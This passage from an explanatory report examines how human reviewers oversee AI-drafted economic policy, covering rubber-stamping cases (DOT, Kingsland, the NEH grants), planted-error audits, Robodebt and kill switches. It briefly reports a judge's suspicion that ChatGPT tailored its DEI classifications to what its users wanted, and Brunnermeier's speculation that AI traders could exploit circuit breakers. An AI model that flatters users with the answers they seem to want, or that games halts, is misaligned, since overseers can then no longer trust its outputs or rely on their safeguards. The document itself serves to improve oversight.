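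Neither analysis reports how often reviewers caught wrong recommendations. Both measure the quality of the final result, so a reviewer who catches many errors but also rejects many sound answers could score the same as one who does neither. The averages also don't give extra weight to rare, severe mistakes, though catching those may be the main reason to have a reviewer.

How a ministry should use these systems may depend on the task. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two working alone when choosing from a fixed set of options. They scored 0.19 higher when creating something, such as a text, although that gain could be due to chance. Setting a subsidy rate is closer to the first kind of task, and drafting a regulation is closer to the second. But an official can improve a draft and still miss a clause that lets some companies avoid a tax.

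Checking a language model's work also takes time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check how a language model had graded student tests. The reviewers had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the model's typical weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline cases.

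These workshops were about designing better tools and did not measure how many grading errors people caught. But the time limit is a realistic problem. If an AI system writes a 200-page justification for a new regulation in a few minutes, a reviewer with one afternoon will also have to choose which parts to check. The share of errors the reviewer catches will then depend partly on whether the errors are in those parts.

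### Wrong by whose standard?

A reviewer may notice a problem and still accept the recommendation because it serves another aim. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results.

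The researchers recruited 528 people as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group decided alone, a second received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

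Participants followed the generic and fair systems equally often, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic system from causing discrimination. The researchers had warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and had shown them how much each characteristic counted. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

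The payment rules make it harder to conclude that the participants failed to spot bad advice. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants did. On the data used to develop the two systems, the generic one was about 91–92% accurate and the fair one 84.5%, so a participant who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow the generic one. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

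The ministry could create the same conflict by accident. If it judges reviewers by the quarterly job count, they have little reason to reject a subsidy that encourages very short jobs. The hit rate for that kind of mistake could be close to zero even if every reviewer understands the problem.

### Learning from mistakes

To improve with practice, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor algorithmic recommendations, even when they were given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Explanations don't seem to help reliably. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

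Some feedback makes decisions worse. The weaker bail judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. That case provided almost no information about the next defendant, and the extra detentions didn't measurably improve the judges' results. A finance ministry could make the same mistake after a newspaper reports that one employer abused the subsidy.

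Public pressure is also a poor substitute for feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal afterwards. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so agreeing with the algorithm more often didn't make the judges' decisions more accurate.

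Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can also lead people to disregard it, even if it is still more accurate than a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research on this tendency, called *algorithm aversion*. It would raise both a reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. To raise only the hit rate, the reviewer has to learn which recommendations tend to be wrong, and that takes many examples. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, someone who reviews 50 can expect to see only two or three wrong ones.

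*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (Joint Research Centre, EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible advice, but the paper's experiment didn't test it, because all three groups made their choices without such data.

### Four proposals a year

The evidence is most relevant to economic policy that involves many similar decisions, such as approving employers' claims or flagging suspicious payments. Reviewers of these decisions see many cases, can look up records, and often learn within months whether a claim was valid. A ministry can check a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations to estimate how often reviewers accept wrong ones and reject correct ones.

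The hit rate is much harder to measure for the quarterly subsidy rate. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the ministry will receive one wrong proposal every five years on average. To estimate a hit rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, it would need about 92 wrong proposals, which would take 460 years. Even the bail judges, who averaged about 610 cases each, had too few for the researchers to say reliably how good any one judge was.

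The ministry could instead test its officials on old proposals with planted errors, such as an outdated figure or a budget that doesn't add up. With about 100 altered proposals and a few hundred sound ones, it could get a rough estimate of both rates in weeks. The results would overstate officials' usual performance if they paid more attention because they knew it was a test. The method also works only for errors that someone can plant with confidence, so it can't test whether officials catch a wrong forecast of employers' behaviour unless someone already knows the right one.

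Officials are therefore more likely to be useful if they check what they can assess better than the system can, such as whether the data are current, whether the proposal serves the stated aim, and whether something has happened that the system has no information about. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for this, since results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only experiments that compare different ways of dividing the work could show that the division caused the better results.

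Most of this evidence also concerns people who decide alone, whereas economic decisions often go through a committee. Suppose three officials review the 1,000 recommendations from the first example. Each catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Wrong ones caught, of 50 | Sound ones rejected, of 950 | Share of rejections that are right |
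|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Any one of three can reject | 47 | 257 | 15% |
| Two of three must agree to reject | 32 | 27 | 55% |

A majority rule greatly reduces false alarms but catches only slightly more errors. Letting any one official reject a proposal catches nearly all errors but also stops more than a quarter of sound proposals.

These gains depend on the officials making different mistakes. If all three rely on the same briefing, the committee may do little better than one person. The ministry can reduce this problem by having one official check the data, another the likely response of employers, and a third the budget. But a majority vote would then be a poor rule, because the two who hadn't looked at the data could outvote the only one who had.

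## Why does review become rubber-stamping, and what prevents it?

Three officials with different jobs can catch more errors than one, but only if each of them checks something. *Rubber-stamping* is formal approval by a person who has not assessed what they are approving. In the records, it looks the same as careful agreement. Conscientious people do it too, because workload, habit and fear of blame can make approval easier than refusal.

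### More drafts than anyone can check

The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule could be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

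Faster drafting doesn't make checking faster. Suppose a team can properly check two rules a month, and Gemini lets the department draft ten. The team must then either let eight wait or give each one a fifth of the time it needs. Checking may also take longer than before, because a person who drafts a rule looks up the statutes and notices conflicts along the way, while a person who receives a finished draft has to do that work from scratch.

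The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created in 2025, claimed that AI would save 93% of the hours spent on rulemaking, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. If a rule now takes 1,000 hours, that would leave 70 hours for everything people still do, including checking the legal basis and the cost estimates.

It's unclear what came of the DOT plan. One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, but the department did not respond to questions. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading the way. In April, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) still described the drafting as a reported plan. Because US agencies don't disclose AI use for specific regulations,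 outsiders can't tell whether Gemini has drafted any rule published since then.

### Automation bias and a $25 fee

Even a reviewer with enough time to check a draft may not do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than one would otherwise do. It probably helps explain why radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI system's suggestion was wrong. Language models add to the problem because their drafts are fluent and properly formatted, which readers usually take as signs of careful work.

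Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) shows what rubber-stamping can look like. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), gave the reporter Steven Hsieh his full ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. In December 2025, Spell wanted rules for data centres, so he gave ChatGPT a draft from another Georgia county and asked it to rewrite the text for Kingsland, which took less than a minute. Less than three months later, the city council passed the result 3–0. Before the vote, one council member praised the unknown author for "really good work".

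The ordinance did not fit the city well. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that it referred to a Heavy Industrial zoning district that Kingsland doesn't have. It also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power Kingsland normally gives to its council or planning commission. In May 2026 the council repealed the ordinance 4–0, after an environmental group pointed out that the city had not held a public hearing. Spell told Transformer that the law may not have required one, since the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code.

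An earlier ordinance, on preventing water from flowing back into the public supply, is closer to economic policy, though on a very small scale, because it came with fees. In October 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT for it in one sentence. ChatGPT offered a fuller version, then a resolution that set fees, then a guide for staff and customers, and he replied "yes" to each offer. The session lasted three minutes, according to El País's *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word, and the fees took effect.

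The city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, said he had read the ordinance before the council voted. When Hsieh later asked him about a $50 inspection fee, he didn't recognise it. He also said the $25 annual charge for each device was a mistake, because customers were supposed to pay it only once. Gaddy knew the right answer when someone asked about that particular fee, but reading the whole ordinance had not been enough to make him notice the error.

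Spell told Transformer that "every single ordinance does get human review", and he said ChatGPT is "not running the city". He also said that the city uses a text as written if it needs no editing, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). That is reasonable in principle, since an unedited draft may be a good one. But Spell couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the minimum distance between small homes and existing housing in another ordinance. When Hsieh asked about the reasons for part of a ban on new apartment buildings, Spell told him to ask GPT.

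The main cause here may be lack of time rather than automation bias, because Spell often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. A city could test this by giving the same reviewer more time with similar drafts. If he then caught many more errors, the workload was the problem, but extra staff would not help much if he approved the drafts just as quickly.

Nobody knows how typical Kingsland is. Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for such transcripts, and Spell's export was by far the most complete. A city that hands over everything may be more relaxed about its use of AI than most, or just more open.

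### Skills that fade and skills that leave

Reviewers may also lose the ability to spot errors. An economist at the labour ministry who used to set the hiring subsidy herself knows which figures tend to be unreliable and how employers reacted to earlier changes. After five years of approving an AI system's proposals, she will have had less practice, and a new colleague will have had none. Call workers whom Allegheny County hired after it introduced its software may likewise lack the practice needed to spot its errors.

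The DOT has lost much of its expertise as staff have left. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. The remaining staff have more drafts to check and fewer specialists to consult.

These examples make a loss of skill plausible but don't measure it. To measure it, the ministry could ask its officials once a year to set a subsidy rate without help, using old data they haven't seen, and compare their choices over time.

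### When refusing costs more than approving

An official may see a problem and approve the proposal anyway. Let $p$ be the probability, in her judgement, that a proposal is wrong. Let $c_A$ be what it costs her to approve a wrong proposal and $c_R$ what it costs her to refuse a sound one. If she weighs only these costs, she refuses when $p\,c_A$ is larger than $(1-p)\,c_R$, or

$$p > \frac{c_R}{c_A + c_R}.$$

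Suppose a wrong subsidy rate does nine times as much harm to the public as an unnecessary refusal. With $c_A = 9$ and $c_R = 1$, the official reviewing the rate should refuse whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. But the penalties she faces herself may be quite different. If she approves a wrong rate, people may blame the software, so her penalty is only 1. If she refuses unnecessarily, she has to explain herself to an impatient minister, a penalty of 3. She will then refuse only if she is more than 75% sure that the proposal is wrong. She will therefore approve some proposals that she thinks are probably mistaken, even though she has read them carefully and doesn't trust the software too much.

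Superiors who want speed make it harder for reviewers to refuse a draft. Zerzan told DOT colleagues that "we want good enough" and "we're flooding the zone". A rule writer who then holds up a draft for two weeks is working against a stated aim of the department. The DOT employees who criticised the plan to ProPublica did so anonymously because they weren't permitted to speak publicly.

### The humanities grants

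The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museums. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In an opinion of 7 May 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructs how officials chose which grants to cancel.

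President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each active grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, according to how closely it related to these subjects. On 12 March, two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before.

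Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no, add an explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. One project traced how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, and its explanation summarised the project and ended with "#DEI".

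Fox and Cavanaugh read the short descriptions but none of the applications or project websites. They had 16 working days between their first meeting at the agency and the main round of cancellations on 2 April. Even working on nothing else for eight hours a day, one of them would have had about five minutes for each of the 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists.

Nobody had told the acting chair, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. He still noticed that some made no sense, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their money, though he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the letters to grantees, typed in McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency's official channels.

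Fox had written to McDonald the day before, "We're getting pressure from the top on this." Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald along.

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, quotes her reply that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had selected the tool and written the prompt. She declared the cancellations void, permanently barred the government from enforcing them, and ordered it to withdraw the letters and notify the grantees.

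The order expressly does not require immediate payment. It's unclear whether the grantees have since been paid or whether the government has appealed. In November 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's appeal in a separate case about University of California researchers, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. The refusal left in place a ruling that for now requires the NEH and another agency to keep funding $59 million in grants, but it did not decide the case before McMahon.

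Ascher writes that DOGE cancelled all of the grants by rubber-stamping ChatGPT's answers. According to the opinion, however, the final lists also drew on the staff's ratings. DOGE cancelled some grants that had no DEI label simply because the previous administration had awarded them, so even a perfect check of ChatGPT's answers would not have saved those grants.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT supplied reasons because it inferred that the users wanted them. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and asking whether something relates "at all" to an undefined term would produce many positive answers anyway. ChatGPT did some of the screening for this spending decision, and the officials got the cuts they wanted. The case therefore shows what happens without meaningful review more than it shows a machine departing from its users' wishes. McDonald found errors, but he had no real power to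 act on them.

### The same override rate in two offices

Supervisors who worry about rubber-stamping often look at the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers refuse or change. A rate near zero looks suspicious, but it is also what one would expect if the AI system is good. The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong ($e$), the reviewer's hit rate ($h$) and her false-alarm rate ($f$):

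$$\text{override rate} = e\,h + (1-e)\,f.$$

In the invented example below, two offices each handle 1,000 recommendations. Both reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of the sound ones.

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong ones refused | 8 | 10 |
| Sound ones refused | 10 | 8 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
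| Wrong ones approved | 2 | 190 |

A supervisor who saw only the override rates could not tell these offices apart, although one approves 95 times as many wrong recommendations as the other. The NEH's ordinary procedure is a real example of a low override rate that may be harmless. The agency's chairs accepted its advisory council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because expert panels had already assessed the applications.

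A high override rate is also weak evidence of how well reviewers are doing their job. The bail judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. If a ministry set a minimum override rate, an idle reviewer could meet it by refusing proposals at random.

*Planted errors* show which of the two offices reviews carefully, because someone knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. Suppose each office slips five altered recommendations into its normal work. The careful reviewer, who catches 80% of errors, has a 94% chance of catching at least three of them. The idle reviewer, who catches 5%, has about a 0.1% chance. Five planted errors are too few to measure either reviewer's hit rate precisely, but they are enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who barely looks.

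The office also has to count false alarms and reliably remove the altered recommendations after the test, before any employer loses a payment. Airport security services face similar problems when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes that matter. If officials plant only misspelt names, reviewers will learn to look for misspelt names. In Kingsland, a good test would have been to change a one-off fee into an annual one, the mistake that got through. At the NEH, a test would probably have shown that McDonald was fairly attentive, but not that other people could ignore his objections.

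### Which other remedies are likely to work?

Nobody appears to have tested remedies for rubber-stamping in reviews of AI-generated economic policy. The cases above show several ways a remedy could fail, but not how well one would work.

Second reviews of approved cases can find real errors that nobody thought to plant. Suppose a second official rechecks 30 randomly chosen approvals in each of the two offices, without knowing what the first reviewer thought, and catches 60% of the errors. She has about a 98% chance of finding at least one error in the idle office and a 4% chance in the careful one. The sample has to come from approvals because appeals and complaints mostly concern refusals, and an employer who receives too large a subsidy has little reason to report it. The method works less well if the second official knows that her own manager signed the approval.

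Reviewers should be less prone to automation bias if they form their own view before seeing the recommendation. Each quarter, the labour ministry's official would write down a subsidy rate and her reason for it before opening the AI system's proposal. She could then focus on any large gap between the two. But her judgement may be worse than the system's, and if she clings to her first answer, she will reject more sound proposals as well as more wrong ones.

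The NEH had something like an independent check by accident, because its staff had already marked certain grants "not applicable" before ChatGPT classified them as DEI. Each disagreement could have prompted someone to read the application, but DOGE treated the staff's ratings as a list of grants that still needed a reason for cancellation. Independent judgements help only if there is a rule for handling conflicts between them, such as requiring a third person to examine the difference before a proposal can proceed.

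Reviewers often have to give written reasons only when they refuse a recommendation. This makes approval the easier choice, so a ministry should also ask for reasons when they approve one. But a written reason can be worthless. At the NEH, ChatGPT wrote an explanation for each grant it classified, which made the lists look more carefully considered than they were. In Kingsland, Spell used ChatGPT to draft his public apology over the data-centre ordinance, then asked it whether the text looked AI-generated.

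The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before approving an AI draft. Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy would have met that standard, even though ChatGPT produced it from a single prompt and the council changed only the contact details before adopting it four days later.

It would be better to require the reviewer to record a fact she checked outside the proposal. Gaddy's experience suggests asking about particular numbers. If the form had listed each fee and required him to enter how often customers should pay it, he would probably have caught the annual charge. Such questions take little time, but they can't reveal a mistake that the form's author didn't think of.

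*Fewer and larger decisions* give reviewers more time for each one. If an official has 40 hours to check 10,000 employers' claims, she has about 14 seconds per claim. She could instead approve the eligibility rule once and then examine 200 randomly chosen claims for 12 minutes each. She could no longer stop errors in the other 9,800 claims, but she had little chance of doing so in 14 seconds each. She would also have a good estimate of how often the rule goes wrong, which she could use to correct it.

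But larger decisions are not always better. Kingsland's council voted on the ordinance, the fees and the guide as one package, which made it easier to miss a single fee. The cancellation of more than 1,400 grants was in effect one large decision. It would have gone better if someone had first defined DEI and tried that definition on 50 applications. Each decision should cover only what the reviewer can examine completely, such as one rule or one fee schedule.

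Ascher proposes a stricter limit, under which agencies would use language models only to the extent that accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. The team that can check two rules a month would then draft only two, however many Gemini could produce. The ministry would lose much of the promised speed, so officials who want speed probably won't adopt such a limit voluntarily.

*Protection for dissent* directly reduces what a reviewer risks by refusing. A ministry can promise that no reviewer will suffer for a refusal made in good faith, and it can send disagreements to someone who is not responsible for the deadline. If these measures cut the personal cost of refusing from 3 to 1 in the formula above, the official would refuse once she was more than 50% sure of an error, instead of 75%. That threshold is still far from the 10% that would serve the public best. To reach it,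 she would also need to share responsibility for what she approves, which means keeping her name on the decision and following up on what happened.

McDonald's objection shows the limits of protecting speech alone. He objected by email, which helped the judge establish a year later who had really made the decision, but it saved no grants at the time. To save them, the objection would have had to halt the cancellations automatically until someone with legal authority answered it.

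## Can a policy be undone once it has taken effect?

If an objection halts a decision before it takes effect, there is nothing to undo. Once a policy is in force, *reversal* can mean stopping it, restoring the situation that would have existed without it, or compensating people for harm that can't be repaired. One of these can happen without the others. For instance, the judge in the humanities case voided the grant cancellations but did not order immediate payment.

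### Stopping, restoring and compensating

The labour ministry can stop its hiring subsidy by setting the rate to zero. To restore the earlier situation, it would also have to recover money from employers who would have hired anyway and find work for people whom employers passed over in favour of subsidised workers. It could offer those people compensation instead, but it probably couldn't identify them.

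| Policy | Stopping it | Restoring the earlier situation | Compensating for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | Quick, at the next meeting | Mostly impossible, since loans and layoffs have already happened | Almost never, because nobody can say who lost how much |
| Tax credit | Usually from the next tax year | Possible only by taking money back from people who claimed it in good faith | Possible for firms that lose a promised credit |
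| Benefit cut | From the next payment | Back payments replace the money, but not a lost home | Possible, because the ministry knows whom it underpaid |
| Tariff | Often within days | Refunds go to importers, while lost suppliers may not return | Rare for shoppers who paid higher prices |
| Published regulation | Often slow, because repeal can require the same procedure as adoption | Firms have already paid for new equipment | Rare |

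An interest rate change is the easiest of these policies to stop, but any harm it has already done is nearly the hardest to repair. The harm from a benefit cut is easier to repair because the ministry has a record of each payment and a rule for what it should have been.

Reversal is also harder when the mistake was in people's favour. If the ministry paid too much, it can undo the mistake only by demanding money back from people who may have done nothing wrong and already spent it.

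### Why effects outlast the instrument

Some effects last because people have made decisions they can't take back. An employer who expects several years of subsidy may buy machines, sign a lease or open a second site, and the costs remain when the subsidy ends. Workers left unemployed for a year by a bad policy lose some of their skills, and some employers will treat the gap as a bad sign even after the ministry has corrected the policy.

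Legal obligations can keep a policy running after the government decides to end it. If the ministry has promised twelve monthly payments for every new hire, it can refuse new claims immediately but will probably have to honour the existing ones. With steady hiring, those payments would fall evenly to zero over the next year and cost the same in total as six more months at the full rate. Courts in many countries also give some protection to people who relied on an official promise, even a mistaken one.

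Expectations change more slowly than a rate does. Employers who have seen the ministry introduce a subsidy and abruptly withdraw it have reason to doubt that the next one will last, so the ministry may have to pay more to get the same response.

Finally, the ministry may no longer be able to run the old policy, which is the only cause of lasting effects that it fully controls. If it dismissed the team that set the subsidy and let the old software lapse, it has to rebuild both before it can go back.

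### What delay costs

A simple formula gives the cost of a mistaken policy:

$$C = h\,(t_1 + t_2 + t_3) + I.$$

Here $h$ is the harm per month, $t_1$ is the time until supervisors detect the deviation, $t_2$ is the time they take to decide, $t_3$ is the time it takes to unwind the policy, and $I$ is harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a badly set subsidy does €10 million of harm a month. The ministry needs 18 months to detect this, three to decide what to do, and six to unwind the payments, and another €40 million of harm is permanent. The total is

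$$10 \times (18 + 3 + 6) + 40 = 310 \text{ million euros}.$$

Cutting detection time from 18 months to six would save €120 million, while cutting decision time from three months to one would save only €20 million. With these numbers, the ministry should improve monitoring before it tries to speed up decisions.

The formula treats permanent harm as a fixed sum, but the harm usually grows while the policy runs. If the €40 million builds up evenly over the 27 months, detecting the problem a year earlier saves about another €18 million.

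A small deviation can do more harm than a large one because it takes longer to detect. By the earlier calculation, the ministry could detect a 2-point shortfall in employment after two quarters but would need 25 quarters to detect a half-point shortfall. If harm is proportional to the shortfall, the smaller one does one-fourth as much harm each quarter but about three times as much in total before the ministry can detect it.

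### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a case where the problem took longer to reverse than to detect. The scheme was automated but did not use AI. Progress in Political Economy, an academic blog, describes a simple algorithm that averaged people's earnings over the year, with less human investigation of discrepancies than before. The scheme was itself an attempt to correct past mistakes by recovering welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

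*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, describes how the scheme worked. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over a period. It then compared the resulting fortnightly income with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who didn't provide enough information owed a debt. The department collected it by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts.

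Averaging misstates fortnightly income for anyone whose earnings are uneven. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while receiving benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Comparing that average with her reports makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

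Officials knew of serious problems before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. That year the Department of Human Services also compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of the debts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The proposal that ministers took to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging, and wrongly stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

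More warnings followed. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* reports that officials discontinued a review commissioned in 2017 after it had found many flaws, and that a private law firm also questioned whether the scheme was lawful in 2018. The government still continued to raise debts by averaging alone until November 2019.

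A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. By that date, the problem had taken at most 18 months to detect, counting from July 2015, but the government took another 34 months to stop. If the department collected money at a steady rate, it collected about two thirds of the total during those 34 months. Better statistics would have done little to shorten this delay, since the Commission thought the problem was already plain when it began.

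The expected savings help explain why ministers and senior officials were reluctant to stop the scheme. The government had counted on saving A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. According to the Commission's figures, which the prime minister read out in Shorten's *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the scheme cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

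### Undoing Robodebt

The government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It could stop this with an announcement, but to restore people's finances it had to refund what it had wrongly collected and write off the remaining debts. According to Shorten, the refunds and write-offs together came to about A$1.7 billion.

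Compensation has taken much longer. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a first settlement of A$112 million for interest and legal costs. The government also agreed not to pursue certain people for invalid debts, and to accept court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. These supported a more serious claim, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million more for the people affected, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

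Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or submit evidence of their individual losses. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped. Only about 116,000 people had registered. One objector pointed out that poor and vulnerable people, who did not have to register for the first settlement, were unlikely to realise they had to register for the second.

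Refunds could not repair all the harm. Beach wrote of the suffering that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme and was confident there were others. The second settlement also covers people in a close relationship with someone who died, if a wrongful debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. It caps compensation for such an illness at A$50,000.

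The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that staff not collect a debt while a person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. This recommendation, one of 57, would have limited this harm even if the averaging rule had stayed in place, because a wrong demand that nobody enforces can still frighten people but doesn't leave them without rent money.

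An AI-generated policy could go uncorrected for years, as Robodebt did, if people who had the warnings didn't act on them. But Robodebt was easier to repair than many AI-generated policies would be. The law defined how much benefit each person should have received, so officials could recalculate debts from proper income records. If an AI system sets a subsidy at 32%, no law defines the rate it should have chosen, so the ministry would have to agree on the correct rate before it could refund anyone.

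### Kill switches and a working fallback

Brunnermeier doubts that supervisors can always switch off an AI system in financial markets, where he thinks circuit breakers and kill switches are "partly an illusion". A circuit breaker is a rule that temporarily halts trading, for example after a sharp fall in prices, and a kill switch shuts down AI trading altogether.

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain sudden crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But AI traders could learn to exploit them. They might rush to sell as a halt approaches, trigger one to shut out competitors, or take positions that profit when trading resumes.

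A kill switch that shuts down trading programs could do more damage than the problem it was meant to solve. These programs supply most of the readily available offers to buy and sell, so shutting them down at once would make it hard for anyone to trade. It would also interrupt hedges, the trades that protect investors against losses on other holdings. Once the market depends on AI traders, people can't simply take over, just as cash could not replace electronic payments if they all failed.

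He proposes keeping a separate market for slower, simpler trading without AI. If the AI-dominated market fails, regulators can let essential business move to the other one. This arrangement is somewhat less efficient in normal times, but it gives people regular practice with the fallback, without which they could not rely on it in a failure.

These arguments come from a speculative paper about trading. A quarterly subsidy doesn't involve decisions made in milliseconds or competitors trying to trigger a halt, though employers could still rush to claim if they expected one. The argument about dependence applies better to the subsidy. If officials switch off the AI system but nobody knows how to calculate a rate, they will either keep using its last proposal or stop the subsidy abruptly, and both can do harm.

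A working fallback needs a simple rule, people who can apply it, and software that doesn't depend on the AI supplier. Suppose the ministry employs five officials to apply the rule when needed, at a total cost of €500,000 a year. If the team shortened the unwinding in the earlier example by one month, it would save €10 million, enough to cover its cost if the ministry needed it once every 20 years. The officials would have to set the rate themselves from time to time to stay in practice.

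The ministry could go further and leave a few regions permanently on the simple rule. Like Brunnermeier's separate market, these regions would keep the fallback in daily use. If the ministry chose them at random, they could also serve as the comparison group for testing the AI system. The drawback is that employers and workers there would get a worse subsidy if the AI system is better.

Brunnermeier also suggests a stress test for banks, in which a widely used AI model fails or its owner suddenly withdraws it. The banks would have to show that they could keep critical functions running with a rival model or an older version. A ministry could run the same exercise over one quarter, with the official fallback rate as a third option, because a fallback clause that nobody has rehearsed may not work when it is needed.

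### When waiting is worth something

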